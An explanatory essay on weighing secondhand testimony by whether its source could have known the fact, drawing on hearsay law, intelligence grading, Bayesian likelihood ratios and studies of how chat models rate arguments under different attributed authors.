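The moves depend heavily on lateral reading, which means leaving an unfamiliar page and opening other tabs to see what others know about it. Sam Wineburg, who ran the Lexington study, and Sarah McGrew described the habit in *Lateral Reading and the Nature of Expertise* (2019) after watching ten professional fact-checkers, ten historians and 25 Stanford undergraduates evaluate websites. In one task, the participants compared a page from the American Academy of Pediatrics, the main professional body for children's doctors in the United States, with one from the American College of Pediatricians, a small breakaway group. All ten fact-checkers judged the Academy more reliable, as did half of the historians and a fifth of the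 students.

The historians' result is surprising because they were so good at looking at the author first when they read documents about Lexington. On the web, many of them stayed on the page and judged it by its contents and appearance, both of which its owner controls. The fact-checkers left the page within moments and looked up the owner elsewhere.

Students can learn to read laterally. In a 2021 study, Jessica Brodsky, Patricia Brooks and colleagues, including Caulfield, tested his curriculum in a college civics course. They compared 136 students who took it with 94 who had the usual lessons from the same instructors. Afterwards, the first group was more likely to read laterally and to judge correctly whether information was trustworthy. Some still never read laterally, and the researchers didn't test whether the improvement lasted. In a 2022 study of 499 high-school students, Wineburg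 and other colleagues also found larger gains in classes that had six lessons on such methods than in matched classes that had none.

Students in these trials earn credit mainly for working out who is behind a website, which is more about the source's reputation than about what the source could have observed. A student who investigated the warehouse columnist would learn that he is a real journalist at a real newspaper. Looking for better coverage could mislead her if it turned up forty rewrites of the guard's quotation. She would have to trace the claim to reach the man at the gate.

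### What happens to a story in retelling

Tracing also matters because people change a story when they pass it on. Gordon Allport and Leo Postman measured this in *The Psychology of Rumor* (1947). In their experiment, someone described a slide of a busy scene, in about twenty details, to a person who could not see it. That person repeated the description to a newcomer, who repeated it to another, and so on through six or seven people. After five or six retellings, about 70% of the details were lost, even though almost no time passed between retellings.

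People also altered some of the details they kept. In one slide, a white man holding a razor was arguing with a Black man on a train. In more than half of the chains that began with this slide, somebody said the Black man was holding the razor. Allport and Postman concluded that people reshape a story to fit what they expect.

The 70% figure is too high for most news. Participants spoke in front of an audience without notes, while a reporter can record the guard and call him back. But even careful retelling changes some things. Reuters warns its staff that when a French politician gives an interview to an American newspaper, a quotation translated back into French will almost certainly be wrong.

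In 1987 Molly Treadway and Michael McCloskey showed that writers on eyewitness testimony had often misreported the experiment, citing it as evidence that eyewitnesses misremember what they see. The people who moved the razor in their retellings had only heard about the slide, so the experiment measured what happens to secondhand reports.

### What a court will hear

American federal courts control such reports with two rules. One, *Rule 602. Need for Personal Knowledge* in the Federal Rules of Evidence, lets a witness testify about a matter only if there is enough evidence for a jury to find that she has personal knowledge of it. The drafters quoted an older formula that a witness to a visible or audible fact "must have had an opportunity to observe, and must have actually observed" it. The company spokesperson could testify about what she saw at nine, but not that the fire came first.

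The requirement is easy to meet because the witness's own testimony can be enough. The guard needs only to say that he was at the gate and heard the bang. The other side can then question him about where he stood and what he could hear, and the jury decides how much to believe him. Expert witnesses do not need personal knowledge of the facts behind their opinions. A fire scientist who has never visited the site could explain why clean glass suggests that the windows broke early, but the columnist could not give his views on the explosion.

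The other rule excludes hearsay, which is a statement made outside the current trial that someone offers as proof of what it asserts. Suppose the guard told a colleague about the explosion. According to the drafters' note to Rule 602 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a witness in the colleague's position cannot testify about the explosion, because he has no personal knowledge of it. He knows what the guard told him, but the hearsay rule usually excludes that too.

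The introduction to the Federal Rules of Evidence's *Article VIII. Hearsay* (2013) explains the rule against hearsay. Testimony depends on how well a witness perceived something, remembered it and put it into words. Courts test these by having the witness swear an oath, appear in person and answer the other side's questions. If a colleague testifies to what a guard told him, the court can't test the guard's account this way.

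So a statement can be hearsay even if the person who made it witnessed the event. A letter the guard wrote that morning would be hearsay if a lawyer offered it to prove that there was a bang, although nobody was better placed to hear it. An assistant that copied the rule literally would have to throw out almost everything it reads. The exceptions are more useful to it, because each is based on a theory about when an untested statement is safe to use.

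One exception covers excited utterances, which Indiana University's *Rule 803. Exceptions to the Rule Against Hearsay* defines as statements about a startling event by someone still "under the stress of excitement that it caused". If the guard shouted into his radio at 2:11 that something had blown up, anyone who heard him could testify to what he said. The theory is that a startled person has had no time to make up a lie. The drafters of the federal rule acknowledged the objection that excitement also makes people worse observers. The crews in the Gulf of Tonkin were probably both sincere and excited. A quick, emotional report is therefore good evidence that the speaker believes it, but weaker evidence that he understood what he saw.

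Courts also admit business records. *Rule 803. Exceptions to the Rule Against Hearsay* (2018), in the Federal Rules of Evidence, covers a record that a business makes as a regular practice, at or near the time of the event, from information supplied by someone with knowledge of it. The assumption is that people keep routine records accurately because they need them for their work. The warehouse's alarm log and stock records would probably qualify.

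A court might not admit a report that a company commissioned after a fire to defend itself. In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), the US Supreme Court rejected a train driver's account of a crash that the railway offered in its defence, because such reports were mainly useful in lawsuits rather than in running trains. New York's highest court had excluded a police report in *Johnson v. Lutz* (1930) because the officer took his information from bystanders, who had no duty to report accurately. Similarly, a guard's logbook may be a poor record of smoke that a passing driver mentioned, even if it records the guard's own actions well.

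The exception for statements against interest, in Rule 804(b)(3), applies only if the speaker is unavailable, for instance because he has died. It covers statements so damaging to the speaker's money, property or legal position that a reasonable person would make them only if he believed them to be true. In *Williamson v. United States* (1994) the Supreme Court limited the exception to the individual remarks that hurt the speaker. A man caught with cocaine in his car had admitted knowing about it, which hurt him, but he also said it belonged to someone else, which could help him by shifting the blame. If the guard admits that he was dozing and also says that the contractor had ordered him to work a double shift, only the part about dozing deserves extra weight.

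The drafters noted that all of these exceptions still require the person who made the original statement to have firsthand knowledge, even though he is not in court. The main departure is that one side in a lawsuit may use the other side's statements against it, whether or not the speaker had such knowledge. If the spokesperson had announced that there was an explosion, someone suing the company could present her statement to the jury, even though she arrived at nine. The drafters based this rule on the adversarial nature of trials and did not claim that such statements are especially reliable, so an assistant has no reason to imitate it.

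### Grading the source and the information separately

Intelligence services can rarely cross-examine anyone and can't safely ignore hearsay, so they keep doubtful reports and label them. NATO countries grade reports with a letter for the source and a number for the information.

| Letter | Source | Number | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
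| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Cannot be judged | 6 | Cannot be judged |

An analyst can use the two parts to record that a good source has passed on something unlikely (A5), or that a stranger's report has been confirmed (F1). But neither part directly records whether the source could have observed the event. The US Army's 2006 manual on human intelligence describes an A source partly by its track record of complete reliability. The number depends largely on agreement with other reports, so an analyst who didn't notice that the reports had a common origin could have given the Glasgow arrest a 1.

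British police grade a source's access to the information as well as its reliability. Officers mark a source as reliable, untested or not reliable, and separately mark whether the source knows the information directly or indirectly. The night guard would be an untested source with direct knowledge of the bang. The newspaper might be a reliable source with indirect knowledge. Indirect knowledge gets a higher mark if other evidence corroborates it, and the clean glass in the yard could corroborate the newspaper's report, but the column could not.

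## Calculating how much a report should change a belief

An analyst can't work out from grades like these how much to believe a report. Tucker's *From Unreliable Sources*, a philosopher's critique of intelligence methods, objects that NATO's system never combines its two grades. An analyst can use probability theory to combine them if someone can estimate how often a source in that position would make the same report when it was true and when it was false.

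### The likelihood ratio

A report's likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the report is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a guard at the gate would report a bang in 90% of fires that began with an explosion. He would also report one in 10% of other fires, because a roof fell or a shutter slammed. His report of a bang then has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 / 0.1 = 9. These figures, like all those for the warehouse, are invented.

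David Schum, who studied evidence in law and intelligence from the 1960s, borrowed the two rates from hearing tests. *Thoughts About A Science Of Evidence* (Schum, 2005) explains that people in these tests say whether they heard a faint signal, and on some trials the experimenter plays only noise. The hit rate, h, is the chance that someone says yes when there was a signal, and the false alarm rate, f, is the chance that they say yes when there was only noise. Someone who always says yes has a hit rate and a false alarm rate of 1, so the ratio h/f is also 1 and their answers shouldn't change a belief about whether there was a signal.

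A reader also needs a prior, which is the probability he gave the claim before hearing the report. Suppose he thinks that one in five fires like this begins with an explosion. His prior is 0.2, or odds of 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. Using Bayes' rule, he multiplies these odds by the likelihood ratio, which gives 0.25 × 9 = 2.25. As a probability, that is 2.25 / 3.25, or about 0.69, so one good witness makes the explosion more likely than not but leaves plenty of doubt.

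### When the source may not have been there

The ratio of 9 assumes that the guard was at the gate. But he may have been asleep in a back office and heard about the bang from a firefighter. Let a be the probability that he had access, and g the probability that a source without access makes the claim anyway. The value of g is the same whether or not there was an explosion, because nothing connects such a source to what happened.

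If there was an explosion, the guard can come to report it in two ways. He had access and heard it, with probability a·h, or he had no access and said so anyway, with probability (1 − a)·g. If there was no explosion, the same reasoning gives a·f and (1 − a)·g. Dividing one total by the other gives the likelihood ratio:

**(a·h + (1 − a)·g) / (a·f + (1 − a)·g)**

With h = 0.9, f = 0.1 and g = 0.5, the results are as follows.

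| Probability of access (a) | Likelihood ratio | Probability of an explosion, from a prior of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 2.33 | 0.37 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.20 |

In the last row the formula reduces to g / g, which is 1. This is the arithmetic behind Langlois and Seignobos's rule that a statement is void if its author could not have had any information. The probability stays at 0.20 because a worthless report is not evidence for or against the claim.

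The ratio depends heavily on g. Suppose there is an even chance that the guard had access. If he usually admits when he doesn't know, g might be 0.05, and the ratio rises to 6.3 because his speaking at all suggests that he was there. If he offers an explanation for every fire, whether or not he saw it, g might be 0.95, and the ratio falls to 1.8.

### Relays and copies

Now suppose that the reader has only the newspaper, and that each relay correctly passes on what it was told with probability 0.9 and otherwise reverses it. If there was an explosion, the newspaper reports one when the guard and the newspaper are both right (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81) or both wrong (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01), for a total of 0.82. If there was no explosion, the newspaper reports one when exactly one of them is wrong (0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18). The ratio is 0.82 / 0.18, or 4.56, about half the ratio for the guard's own statement.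 The same calculation applies to each further relay.

| What the reader has | Likelihood ratio | Probability, from a prior of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| The guard's own statement | 9 | 0.69 |
| One relay | 4.56 | 0.53 |
| Two relays in a row | 3.10 | 0.44 |
| Three relays in a row | 2.39 | 0.37 |
| Three newspapers, two of which copied the other | 4.56 | 0.53 |
| Three newspapers that each heard the guard | 8.89 | 0.69 |
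| One guard, three newspapers, wrongly multiplied as if independent | 94.5 | 0.96 |

Tucker uses a simpler method, multiplying the reliabilities along the chain. If a claim reaches a source with 0.5 reliability and the source passes it on with 0.9 reliability, the result is 0.45. This leaves out the chance that two mistakes cancel, which can happen with a yes-or-no claim but matters little for a detailed story.

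Long chains are common. *Hearsay, Double Hearsay, and Bayesian Updates*, a lawyer's post on the forum LessWrong, counts six steps between the world and a reader's understanding of a science headline, including the experiment, the recorded data, the scientist's interpretation and the journalist's article. Six relays, each accurate 90% of the time, would reduce the likelihood ratio of the guard's report from 9 to about 1.5.

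The kind of mistake matters as well as the number of steps. If a newspaper sometimes omits a bang that the guard reported but never invents one, the ratio for a published story stays at 9, because omissions reduce true and false reports in the same proportion. If it reports every bang the guard reported but also invents one 10% of the time when the guard reported none, the ratio falls to about 4.8. In judging a published story, a reader should therefore care more about how often the outlet makes things up than about how often it misses things.

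The last three rows of the table concern copies. The two copied articles add nothing, but three newspapers that each interviewed the guard do add something, because they are unlikely to have misheard him in the same way. If he reported a bang, all three pass it on with probability 0.9³ = 0.729, and if he didn't, all three get it wrong with probability 0.001. The ratio is therefore (0.9 × 0.729 + 0.1 × 0.001) / (0.1 × 0.729 + 0.9 × 0.001), or 8.89. The extra interviews remove nearly all doubt about what the guard said, but he is still just as likely to have been wrong, so even a hundred newspapers could not push the ratio above 9.

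Cubing 4.56 would be a mistake because all three reports rest on one man's word. It would give a ratio of about 94.5 and a probability of 0.96. Multiplying the ratios is correct only when the reports are independent. If three guards heard the bang at three different gates and did not talk to one another, their combined ratio would be 9³ = 729.

Agreement between independent sources is even stronger evidence when the claim is specific. Tucker imagines asking two people, neither of whom can remember a seven-digit code, to blurt out a number. The chance that they would match by coincidence is one in ten million, so if they do match, a common origin is the likely explanation, even though neither source is reliable. The philosophers Bovens and Hartmann discuss the same effect in *Testimony* (2003) as "too-odd-not-to-be-true" reasoning, in which an unlikely story from several independent witnesses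 can deserve more confidence than a likely one.

The effect disappears with a single source. Tucker's example is the Iraqi defector code-named Curveball, who gave German intelligence elaborate descriptions of mobile weapons laboratories before the 2003 invasion. American and German services believed his story partly because it was elaborate. Tucker argues that the detail should have made analysts more doubtful, because a detailed story has a lower prior probability and no independent source had confirmed this one.

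### When the source has something to gain

The spokesperson has an interest in denying an explosion and would probably do so whether or not one happened, so a denial from her is much weaker evidence than an admission. Suppose she would admit an explosion with probability 0.2 if there was one and 0.02 if there was not. An admission has a ratio of 0.2 / 0.02 = 10, slightly more than the guard's report. A denial has a ratio of 0.8 / 0.98, or about 0.82, which favours the company's version by a factor of only 1.2. From a prior of 0.2, an admission would raise the probability of an explosion to 0.71 and a denial would lower it to 0.17.

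These figures assume that someone at the company found out what happened and told her. If there is only a 50% chance of that, and without being told she would admit an explosion 2% of the time whether or not one happened, the ratio for an admission drops to 5.5. If she knows only what she saw at nine, it drops to 1.

An interested party's omissions can be more informative than its statements. Suppose the company would release its camera footage 70% of the time if the fire came first, and 5% of the time if the explosion did. Its failure to release the footage then has a ratio of 0.95 / 0.30, or about 3.2, in favour of the explosion coming first, which is much stronger evidence than her denial. *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (2021) describes a related case, where weak evidence for a claim makes listeners believe it less. Its model predicts this only when listeners expect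 the speaker to be trying to persuade them with the strongest evidence available. Fang, Hawkins and colleagues model listeners facing a speaker who misleads without saying anything false. For example, a researcher funded by a drug company might report that some patients improved but omit that most did not.

It would be a mistake to treat every interest as a reason for doubt. Oktar, Sumers and Griffiths (2024), in *A Rational Model of Vigilance in Motivated Communication*, presented a model of how a listener should treat advice from someone with motives of their own. In a fuller version, *Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice* (2025), the speaker cares about a weighted mix of two rewards:

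**λ × the listener's reward + (1 − λ) × the speaker's reward**

λ is the weight the speaker gives to the listener's interests, from 0 for a wholly selfish speaker to 1 for a wholly altruistic one. The speaker tends to recommend the option that scores highest on the weighted mix of their own interests and the listener's, and the listener infers from the recommendation how good the option is. A large commission makes the advice less informative, because the commission alone could explain the recommendation. The commission matters less when λ is high.

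To test this, the researchers asked 626 American adults to judge a credit card recommended by a stranger, a neighbour, a close friend or a partner, who would earn between nothing and $1,000 for the referral. Other scenarios involved houses and medicines. Across the 16 combinations of speaker and incentive in each scenario, the model's predictions correlated with people's average answers at between 0.94 and 0.99, but with individuals' answers at only 0.60 on average. A simple rule that subtracted the speaker's incentive from their benevolence predicted the answers about as well.

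In a second experiment, with 555 people, the speaker's gain was this time good for the listener too. In the credit-card scenario, for example, they split the bonus. People trusted advice more when the speaker stood to gain more, as the model predicted, while the subtraction rule predicted the opposite. An assistant that automatically trusted interested parties less would make the same error. If the spokesperson tells firefighters which chemicals are in the building, the company has a large stake in their believing her, but it also shares their interest in putting the fire out.

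### The investigator outweighs the guard

The investigator did not witness the events, but her evidence is the strongest of the five. Suppose that in 85% of fires where an explosion came first, she would conclude this from the wreck. In 5% of other fires, she would wrongly conclude the same, perhaps because somebody had broken a window earlier that night. Her hit rate is lower than the guard's, but she raises half as many false alarms, so her ratio is 0.85 / 0.05 = 17, nearly twice his. Her report alone would raise a reader's probability from 0.2 to 0.81.

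A reader who starts at 0.2 and hears the sources one after another would reason as follows.

| Source | Likelihood ratio | Probability so far |
|---|---|---|
| Guard: there was a bang first | 9 | 0.69 |
| Newspaper quoting the guard | 1, because the reader already has his statement | 0.69 |
| Columnist | 1 | 0.69 |
| Spokesperson: the fire came first | 0.82 | 0.65 |
| Investigator: clean glass in the yard | 17 | 0.97 |

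The last step is to account for whether she reached her conclusion independently. Suppose there is an even chance that she had read about the blast and would have confirmed it whatever she found. With a = 0.5, g = 1, and her own h and f, the formula gives a ratio of about 1.8 instead of 17, and the final probability drops from 0.97 to 0.76. Most of that doubt would go away if she wrote down what she found before reading the newspaper.

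### What the simple formula leaves out

Schum distinguished a witness's credibility from his competence, which includes access and the ability to understand what he saw. Schum had read intelligence reports that said "We can believe what X told us because he had good access", and he thought this reasoning invited serious errors. Tecuci, Schum and colleagues (2016), in *Assessing the Believability of Evidence*, call it a basic mistake that analysts often make. The formula separates access, a, from how well a source reports once it has access, which h and f describe.

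But h and f each combine several doubts. Schum divided credibility into veracity (does the witness believe what he says?), objectivity (did he form that belief from what he perceived, or from what he expected or wanted?) and observational sensitivity (how good were his senses, and the conditions?). He found 24 questions that lawyers use to attack or support a witness, and fit them all under these three headings. The crews in the Gulf of Tonkin probably had a problem with objectivity, because expecting an attack raises the false alarm rate even in an honest observer with good eyes. For a secondhand report, all three doubts apply to each person in the chain.

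Friedman (1992), in *Infinite Strands, Infinitesimally Thin*, pointed out that this kind of division could go on indefinitely, since a mistake can enter at any moment between an event and a statement about it. He suggested comparing whole stories, told forwards in time. In one story, the guard heard a blast, remembered it and said so. In the other, he heard nothing and made up the blast to explain why he was slow to call for help. The probabilities we assign to these stories are estimates of the top and bottom of the likelihood ratio.

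The formula also treats trust in a source as fixed, although a report can change it. In *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, Bovens and Hartmann (2002) model a source as either perfectly reliable or no better than a random device. In the formula above, h is then 1, f is 0, a is the chance that the source is reliable, and g is the chance that the random device gives a yes. If a and g are both 0.5, a yes has a ratio of 3 and raises the reader's belief in the claim from 0.2 to 0.43. It also lowers the reader's trust in the source from 0.5 to 0.29, because a surprising claim is more likely to come from a source that is guessing.

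Bovens and Hartmann also proved that a second matching report from the same source always adds some support. That makes sense for an instrument that would give a new random reading each time if it were broken, but it doesn't apply to a spokesperson who reads the same statement at three press conferences.

Updating trust can go wrong when reports arrive one at a time. *Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) explains that if a reader revises both the belief and the trust after each report, and uses the new values as the starting point for the next, the order of the reports changes the answer. Suppose a source in Bovens and Hartmann's model says first that there was an explosion and then that there was not. A reader who updates this way ends with a probability of 0.29 that there was an explosion, or 0.26 if the statements come in the opposite order. The right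 answer is 0.20 in both cases, because a source that contradicts itself cannot be perfectly reliable, and in this model its reports therefore give no information. An assistant that reads search results in sequence could make this mistake, and would avoid it by considering all of a source's statements together.

### Where the numbers come from

The best way to estimate h and f is to check a source's past reports against known outcomes, as manufacturers do with pregnancy tests. Few sources in the news have such a record. Tucker notes that sources have often made too few comparable statements to count, and that a record can mislead. An enemy can feed analysts many true but trivial reports before telling one important lie.

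The alternative is to judge a source by whether it agrees with what one already believes. In an example from Merdes and colleagues, a reader sees an acquaintance claim that vaccines cause autism and reasonably trusts that acquaintance less afterwards. This method can be circular, because a reader who starts out wrong will lose trust in the people who could correct him. Merdes and colleagues conclude that neither of the two leading models solves this problem. Hu and Ho (2024), in *Common sense reasoning about credibility*, propose starting from common ground. In their model, a listener judges a source's expertise and intentions from what it says about familiar topics, such as whether broccoli is healthy, and then decides how much to believe it about unfamiliar ones. Experimenters who invent their own cases can fix the inputs, which gives them a correct answer to test or train a model against.

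Anybody would have to guess these numbers for the warehouse, and some guesses matter more than others. Changing the guard's hit rate from 0.9 to 0.8 lowers his ratio only from 9 to 8. Changing his false alarm rate from 0.1 to 0.2 halves the ratio to 4.5, and changing it to 0.05 doubles it to 18, which would put the reader's probability at 0.53 and 0.82 respectively. The prior matters about as much, since the same report would raise a reader's probability from 0.05 to only 0.32.

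So the second decimal place is meaningless, but the comparisons are more reliable. The guard's report is stronger evidence than the spokesperson's denial under any plausible guesses. Tucker makes a similar point about intelligence work, where rough figures are good enough if the competing explanations are far enough apart. Mistakes about who copied whom do much more damage than doubling or halving the false alarm rate, since counting three copied articles as three witnesses inflates the ratio about twentyfold.

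Even accurate inputs can produce false confidence. Schum imagines a team that acted on a hypothesis with a calculated probability of 0.997, with disastrous results because the hypothesis was false. The team had weighed its evidence correctly but left many relevant questions unasked. Schum credits the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen with the remedy of reporting the number of unanswered relevant questions alongside the probability. In the warehouse example, the calculated probability is 0.97 even though nobody outside the company has seen the camera footage.

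## Whether assistants should discount sources that were not there

A source that could not have known what it asserts has a likelihood ratio of 1, so in theory an assistant should give it no weight. But nobody can supply hit rates and false alarm rates for everyone an assistant might quote, so developers need a simpler rule that doesn't require them. There are at least three candidates.

### Three candidate rules

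The simplest rule is to judge what a source asserts and ignore who asserts it. An assistant that followed this rule could not choose between "a bang came before the flames" and "the fire came first", because either could be true. It would have to keep its prior estimate or rely on something irrelevant, such as how many articles repeat each version or how well the columnist writes. The rule does protect sources from prejudice, and it works for the columnist's reasoning about carelessness, which a reader can check without knowing his name.

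Another option is a fixed ranking, with eyewitnesses first, then investigators, newspapers, interested parties and commentators. This puts the guard above the investigator, although her report was nearly twice as strong as his on the invented figures. Moving investigators to the top causes a different mistake. If a user asks what time the bang came, the investigator can't tell from clean window glass, but the guard may have looked at a clock. And any ranking with the company near the bottom places the guard's memory of passing lorries above the stock records.

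The remaining option is to ask how the source of each claim could know it. This separates the guard and the investigator, who each observed something, from the newspaper and the columnist, who both depend on the guard. It also shows that nobody knows yet what the spokesperson was relying on, so the assistant should try to find out.

| Question | Judge content only | Rank witnesses first | Ask how each source could know |
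|---|---|---|---|
| Did a bang come before the flames? | No way to choose | Guard, ahead of the investigator | Guard and investigator, as two observations |
| What did the building hold? | No way to choose | Guard | Spokesperson, if she has read the stock records |
| Was the company careless? | Check the columnist's reasoning | Guard, who could not observe this | Check the reasoning, then ask who could know the facts behind it |

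Asking how a source could know has its own problems. A short quotation rarely includes the answer, so the assistant will often have to answer "unknown". A language model might instead make a plausible guess, for example that a spokesperson must have seen the footage. People can also learn to write "I was there" whether or not they were. A source can also know the truth and lie, as the spokesperson could about the stock, so the assistant has to consider honesty too. The assistant can reduce these errors by searching further or admitting what it doesn't know. Further searching would not help an assistant that ignores sources, or one that always ranks the guard above the stock records.

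There is also a practical reason to discount sources that could not have observed what they describe. They are so numerous that giving each even a little weight would make an assistant far too confident, and anyone could influence its answers by publishing more commentary.

### Why ignoring the source is not neutral

In *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026), Michele Loi of the University of Milan defends paying attention to sources. He wants AI systems to have explicit, public norms for how they form and express beliefs, like the principles companies already publish about harm and honesty.

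His argument depends on a distinction between verification and testimony. A reader can verify a mathematical proof by inspecting it, so the author's name adds nothing. But most of what an assistant reads is testimony, which it can't check this way, so the speaker's expertise, position and motives are evidence. An assistant that ignores them discards information, though it may look impartial.

Loi contrasts two ways of writing such norms, which he calls Platonic and Liberal. The Platonic approach sets a standard of correct reasoning and by default treats the source as a distraction. The Liberal approach sets procedures for inquiry and lets a system consider sources if it does so openly and applies the same logic to every side. He tests a policy by asking whether people who want a cooperative, self-correcting discussion could reasonably reject it.

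He prefers the Liberal approach because source information is sometimes evidence and because nobody can list the right weights in advance. A progressive group that argues for a conservative policy may face a different social penalty from a conservative group that does the reverse, so a rule that treats them identically will misjudge at least one, and nobody could finish writing rules for every case.

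The second reason is more convincing for motives than for access. It is much harder to say in advance what a politician stands to lose by breaking with her party than whether someone who arrived at nine could have seen what happened at 2:10. A developer could therefore leave motives to the assistant's judgement and still give it a fairly firm rule about access.

Loi sketches eight principles. Provenance means showing whether a claim comes from training, retrieval, the conversation or the system's own inference. Transparency means stating judgements about sources openly so that users can dispute them. The others are calibrated confidence, answering challenges with reasons, revising when there are grounds to, describing disagreements fairly, resisting manipulative framing, and crediting statements that disadvantage the speaker.

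Access plays a small part in this scheme, in his discussion of what he calls epistemic standing. His example is an oncologist and a nutritionist who disagree about chemotherapy. He would favour the oncologist because her position lets her learn more about chemotherapy, but he denies that her credentials give her automatic authority. He leaves open how developers should implement these principles, and says they still need to be turned into standards an auditor could apply.

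### Three judgements that models run together

Loi's evidence comes from an exploratory audit of 26 conversations, in which an automated auditor showed models short policy arguments and asked how strong each was on a scale from 0 to 1. The auditor then showed the same text again under various names.

Claude Sonnet 4 gave a score of 0.65 to an argument for keeping Germany's debt brake, a constitutional limit on government borrowing. It gave the same text 0.60 when it was attributed to Saskia Esken, a leader of the centre-left SPD, and explained that the position seemed inconsistent with her party's usual stance. In another conversation, it raised the score of an argument for reforming the debt brake from 0.65 to 0.75 when the argument was attributed to Christian Lindner, a fiscal conservative. It explained that someone like him would support reform only if the economic problems were severe.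 The model treated an unexpected position as a reason to lower one score and raise the other, and gave no criterion for telling the cases apart.

The model also gave contradictory answers about whether the source of an argument should matter. It wrote at the end of one conversation that an argument's strength should not depend on who makes it, but at the end of another, in which its ratings had varied by 0.40, it wrote that considering the source was important. The audit is weak evidence of the size of the effect because the model usually saw all the versions in one conversation, so its earlier ratings could have influenced later ones.

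Loi therefore ran a larger study, *The Argument and the Letterhead*, and registered the plan before collecting the data. He used six texts, a pair arguing opposite sides on each of three topics, American AI policy, the debt brake and Swiss nuclear power. He requested each rating separately and collected 2,976 usable ones from five chat models and an automated evaluator called Jev. The clearest result came from OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, which rated two texts on AI policy under the names of CODEPINK, an anti-war group, and College Republicans, a student group.

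| Argument | Mean rating under CODEPINK | Mean rating under College Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| National security | 0.359 | 0.639 |
| Civil rights | 0.742 | 0.721 |

The effect of the name depended on what the text argued. The gap between the two names was 0.28 on one text and 0.02 in the opposite direction on the other. A general preference for College Republicans doesn't explain this, because that group would have gained about the same amount on both texts. Nor does a difference in quality between the texts, because the better one would have scored higher by the same amount under both names.

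Loi attributes this to the model judging whether the group would plausibly say such a thing. The written evaluations he read support this, including one that contains doubts about whether CODEPINK had produced the national-security argument. But he chose which evaluations to read after collecting the data, and a model's explanation may not match what produced its score.

The study also had no version without a name, so it can't show whether CODEPINK lost points or College Republicans gained them. The effect was not universal, since GPT-4o and Jev showed only small interactions between name and text on every pair he tested. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, the name mattered differently for two German groups that he had placed on the same side of the debt-brake debate, so a simple penalty for switching sides doesn't explain all the results.

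Loi's proposed remedy is to judge separately whether the attribution is authentic, whether the source is credible on this matter, and whether the argument is strong. It is reasonable to doubt that CODEPINK wrote a text, but that doubt isn't a flaw in the text's reasoning.

Suppose someone leaks a memo on the warehouse company's letterhead, in which the writer argues that solvent vapour exploded because the ventilation had been off for two days. The memo is authentic if the company really produced it. Vantage matters to its credibility, which depends on whether the writer was in a position to know about the ventilation. A chemist could test the argument without knowing who wrote the memo, by working out whether two days would be long enough for the vapour to build up.

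If an assistant gave the memo a single score of 0.4, the user would not know whether to look for the author, the maintenance log or a chemist. The judgements can still affect one another. If the memo is a forgery, the assistant should explain that the claim about the ventilation loses its support, though the chemistry does not change.

None of the organisations in Loi's study was reporting something it had witnessed, so the ratings don't show whether models take into account what a source could have observed. They do show that one kind of doubt about a source can affect a model's judgement about something else, and a poorly designed rule about what sources could have observed might have the same effect.

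### Objections to discounting

Sources who were not there can still have access to a fact by examining traces and records, as the investigator did, and experts often know more than witnesses. In many important cases nobody could have witnessed the fact. A man who takes a drug and never has a stroke can't observe what would have happened without it. A statistician who has never met him, but who has the records of ten thousand patients in a controlled trial, is in a much better position to know whether the drug works. "How could you know?" is therefore a better question to train an assistant on than "Were you there?", because it favours the statistician here and the guard on the bang.

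An assistant can still rely on an expert with neither kind of access, such as a fire scientist who has never visited the site, for general points about how fires behave.

Insiders are harder to assess because the people with the best access often have the most to gain. An assistant that used a single trust score might rank a spokesperson below a columnist who has no stake in the matter but knows nothing about it. Judging access and interest separately avoids this mistake.

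Loi would have a system give extra credit to an insider's statement against her own interest only if she really made it, it put her at a real disadvantage that bears on her reliability, and there is enough context to judge that disadvantage. He points out that admitting a weakness can also be a way to persuade. The spokesperson might concede that the alarm was slow so that people will believe her about the explosion.

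Even so, sometimes only insiders know the facts, and they release no records. The assistant then can't resolve the doubt, so it should give the claim and add that its source is well placed to know but has something to gain.

Discounting may also be unfair to witnesses whom people already tend to doubt. The philosopher Miranda Fricker calls it "testimonial injustice" when a listener believes someone less because of prejudice. A night guard who speaks halting English may suffer this when a fluent spokesperson contradicts him. Asking how each could know what happened helps him, since only he was at the gate. By Loi's test, he could reasonably reject a rule that discounted him for being a guard, but the spokesperson could hardly object to being asked how she knows.

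Asking whether a source was there can hurt someone in a dispute with a company if the assistant demands proof of presence. The company owns the cameras and keeps the logs, while the other person has only their word. An assistant that believed only documented access would favour whoever keeps the records. It should therefore treat missing proof as a reason for uncertainty, not as a sign that the person was absent. To guard against prejudice about motives, Loi adds that expectations about a source should rest on its record and public commitments, never on stereotypes about a group. Neither measure removes the problem, because people with few records will still be harder to check.

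Wikipedia appears to have the opposite policy. Under its rule against original research, its volunteer editors should rely mainly on published secondary sources. They may use primary sources, including eyewitness accounts, for plain statements of fact that a reader can check against the source, but may not interpret those sources themselves. This makes sense for an encyclopedia that anyone can edit, because readers have no reason to trust an anonymous editor's opinion about which of three witnesses was confused. They can more safely rely on a historian who has compared all three accounts and whose publisher has reviewed the work.

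The two policies conflict less than they seem to. People who write good secondary sources have usually examined records and compared witnesses, which counts as access. Hugh Trevor-Roper was never in the bunker with Hitler, but his report was more useful than any one guard's account. The columnist did no such work, and Wikipedia's guidance treats opinion pieces as reliable mainly for what their writers think. Where a thorough investigation exists, an assistant should normally prefer it to scattered testimony and mention what it was based on. The main difference is that Wikipedia's editors can wait months for an investigation, while a user who asks about the warehouse on the morning after the fire wants an answer then.

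The last objection is that an argument, unlike testimony, doesn't depend on who makes it. This is true, so an assistant should not discount arguments for lack of access. But writers mix the two. When the columnist writes that the explosion shows how careless the company was, he asserts that there was an explosion and infers carelessness from it. He wasn't there, so he can't vouch for the explosion. Anyone can check the inference, which is weak because a gas main under the street could explode even if the company was careful.

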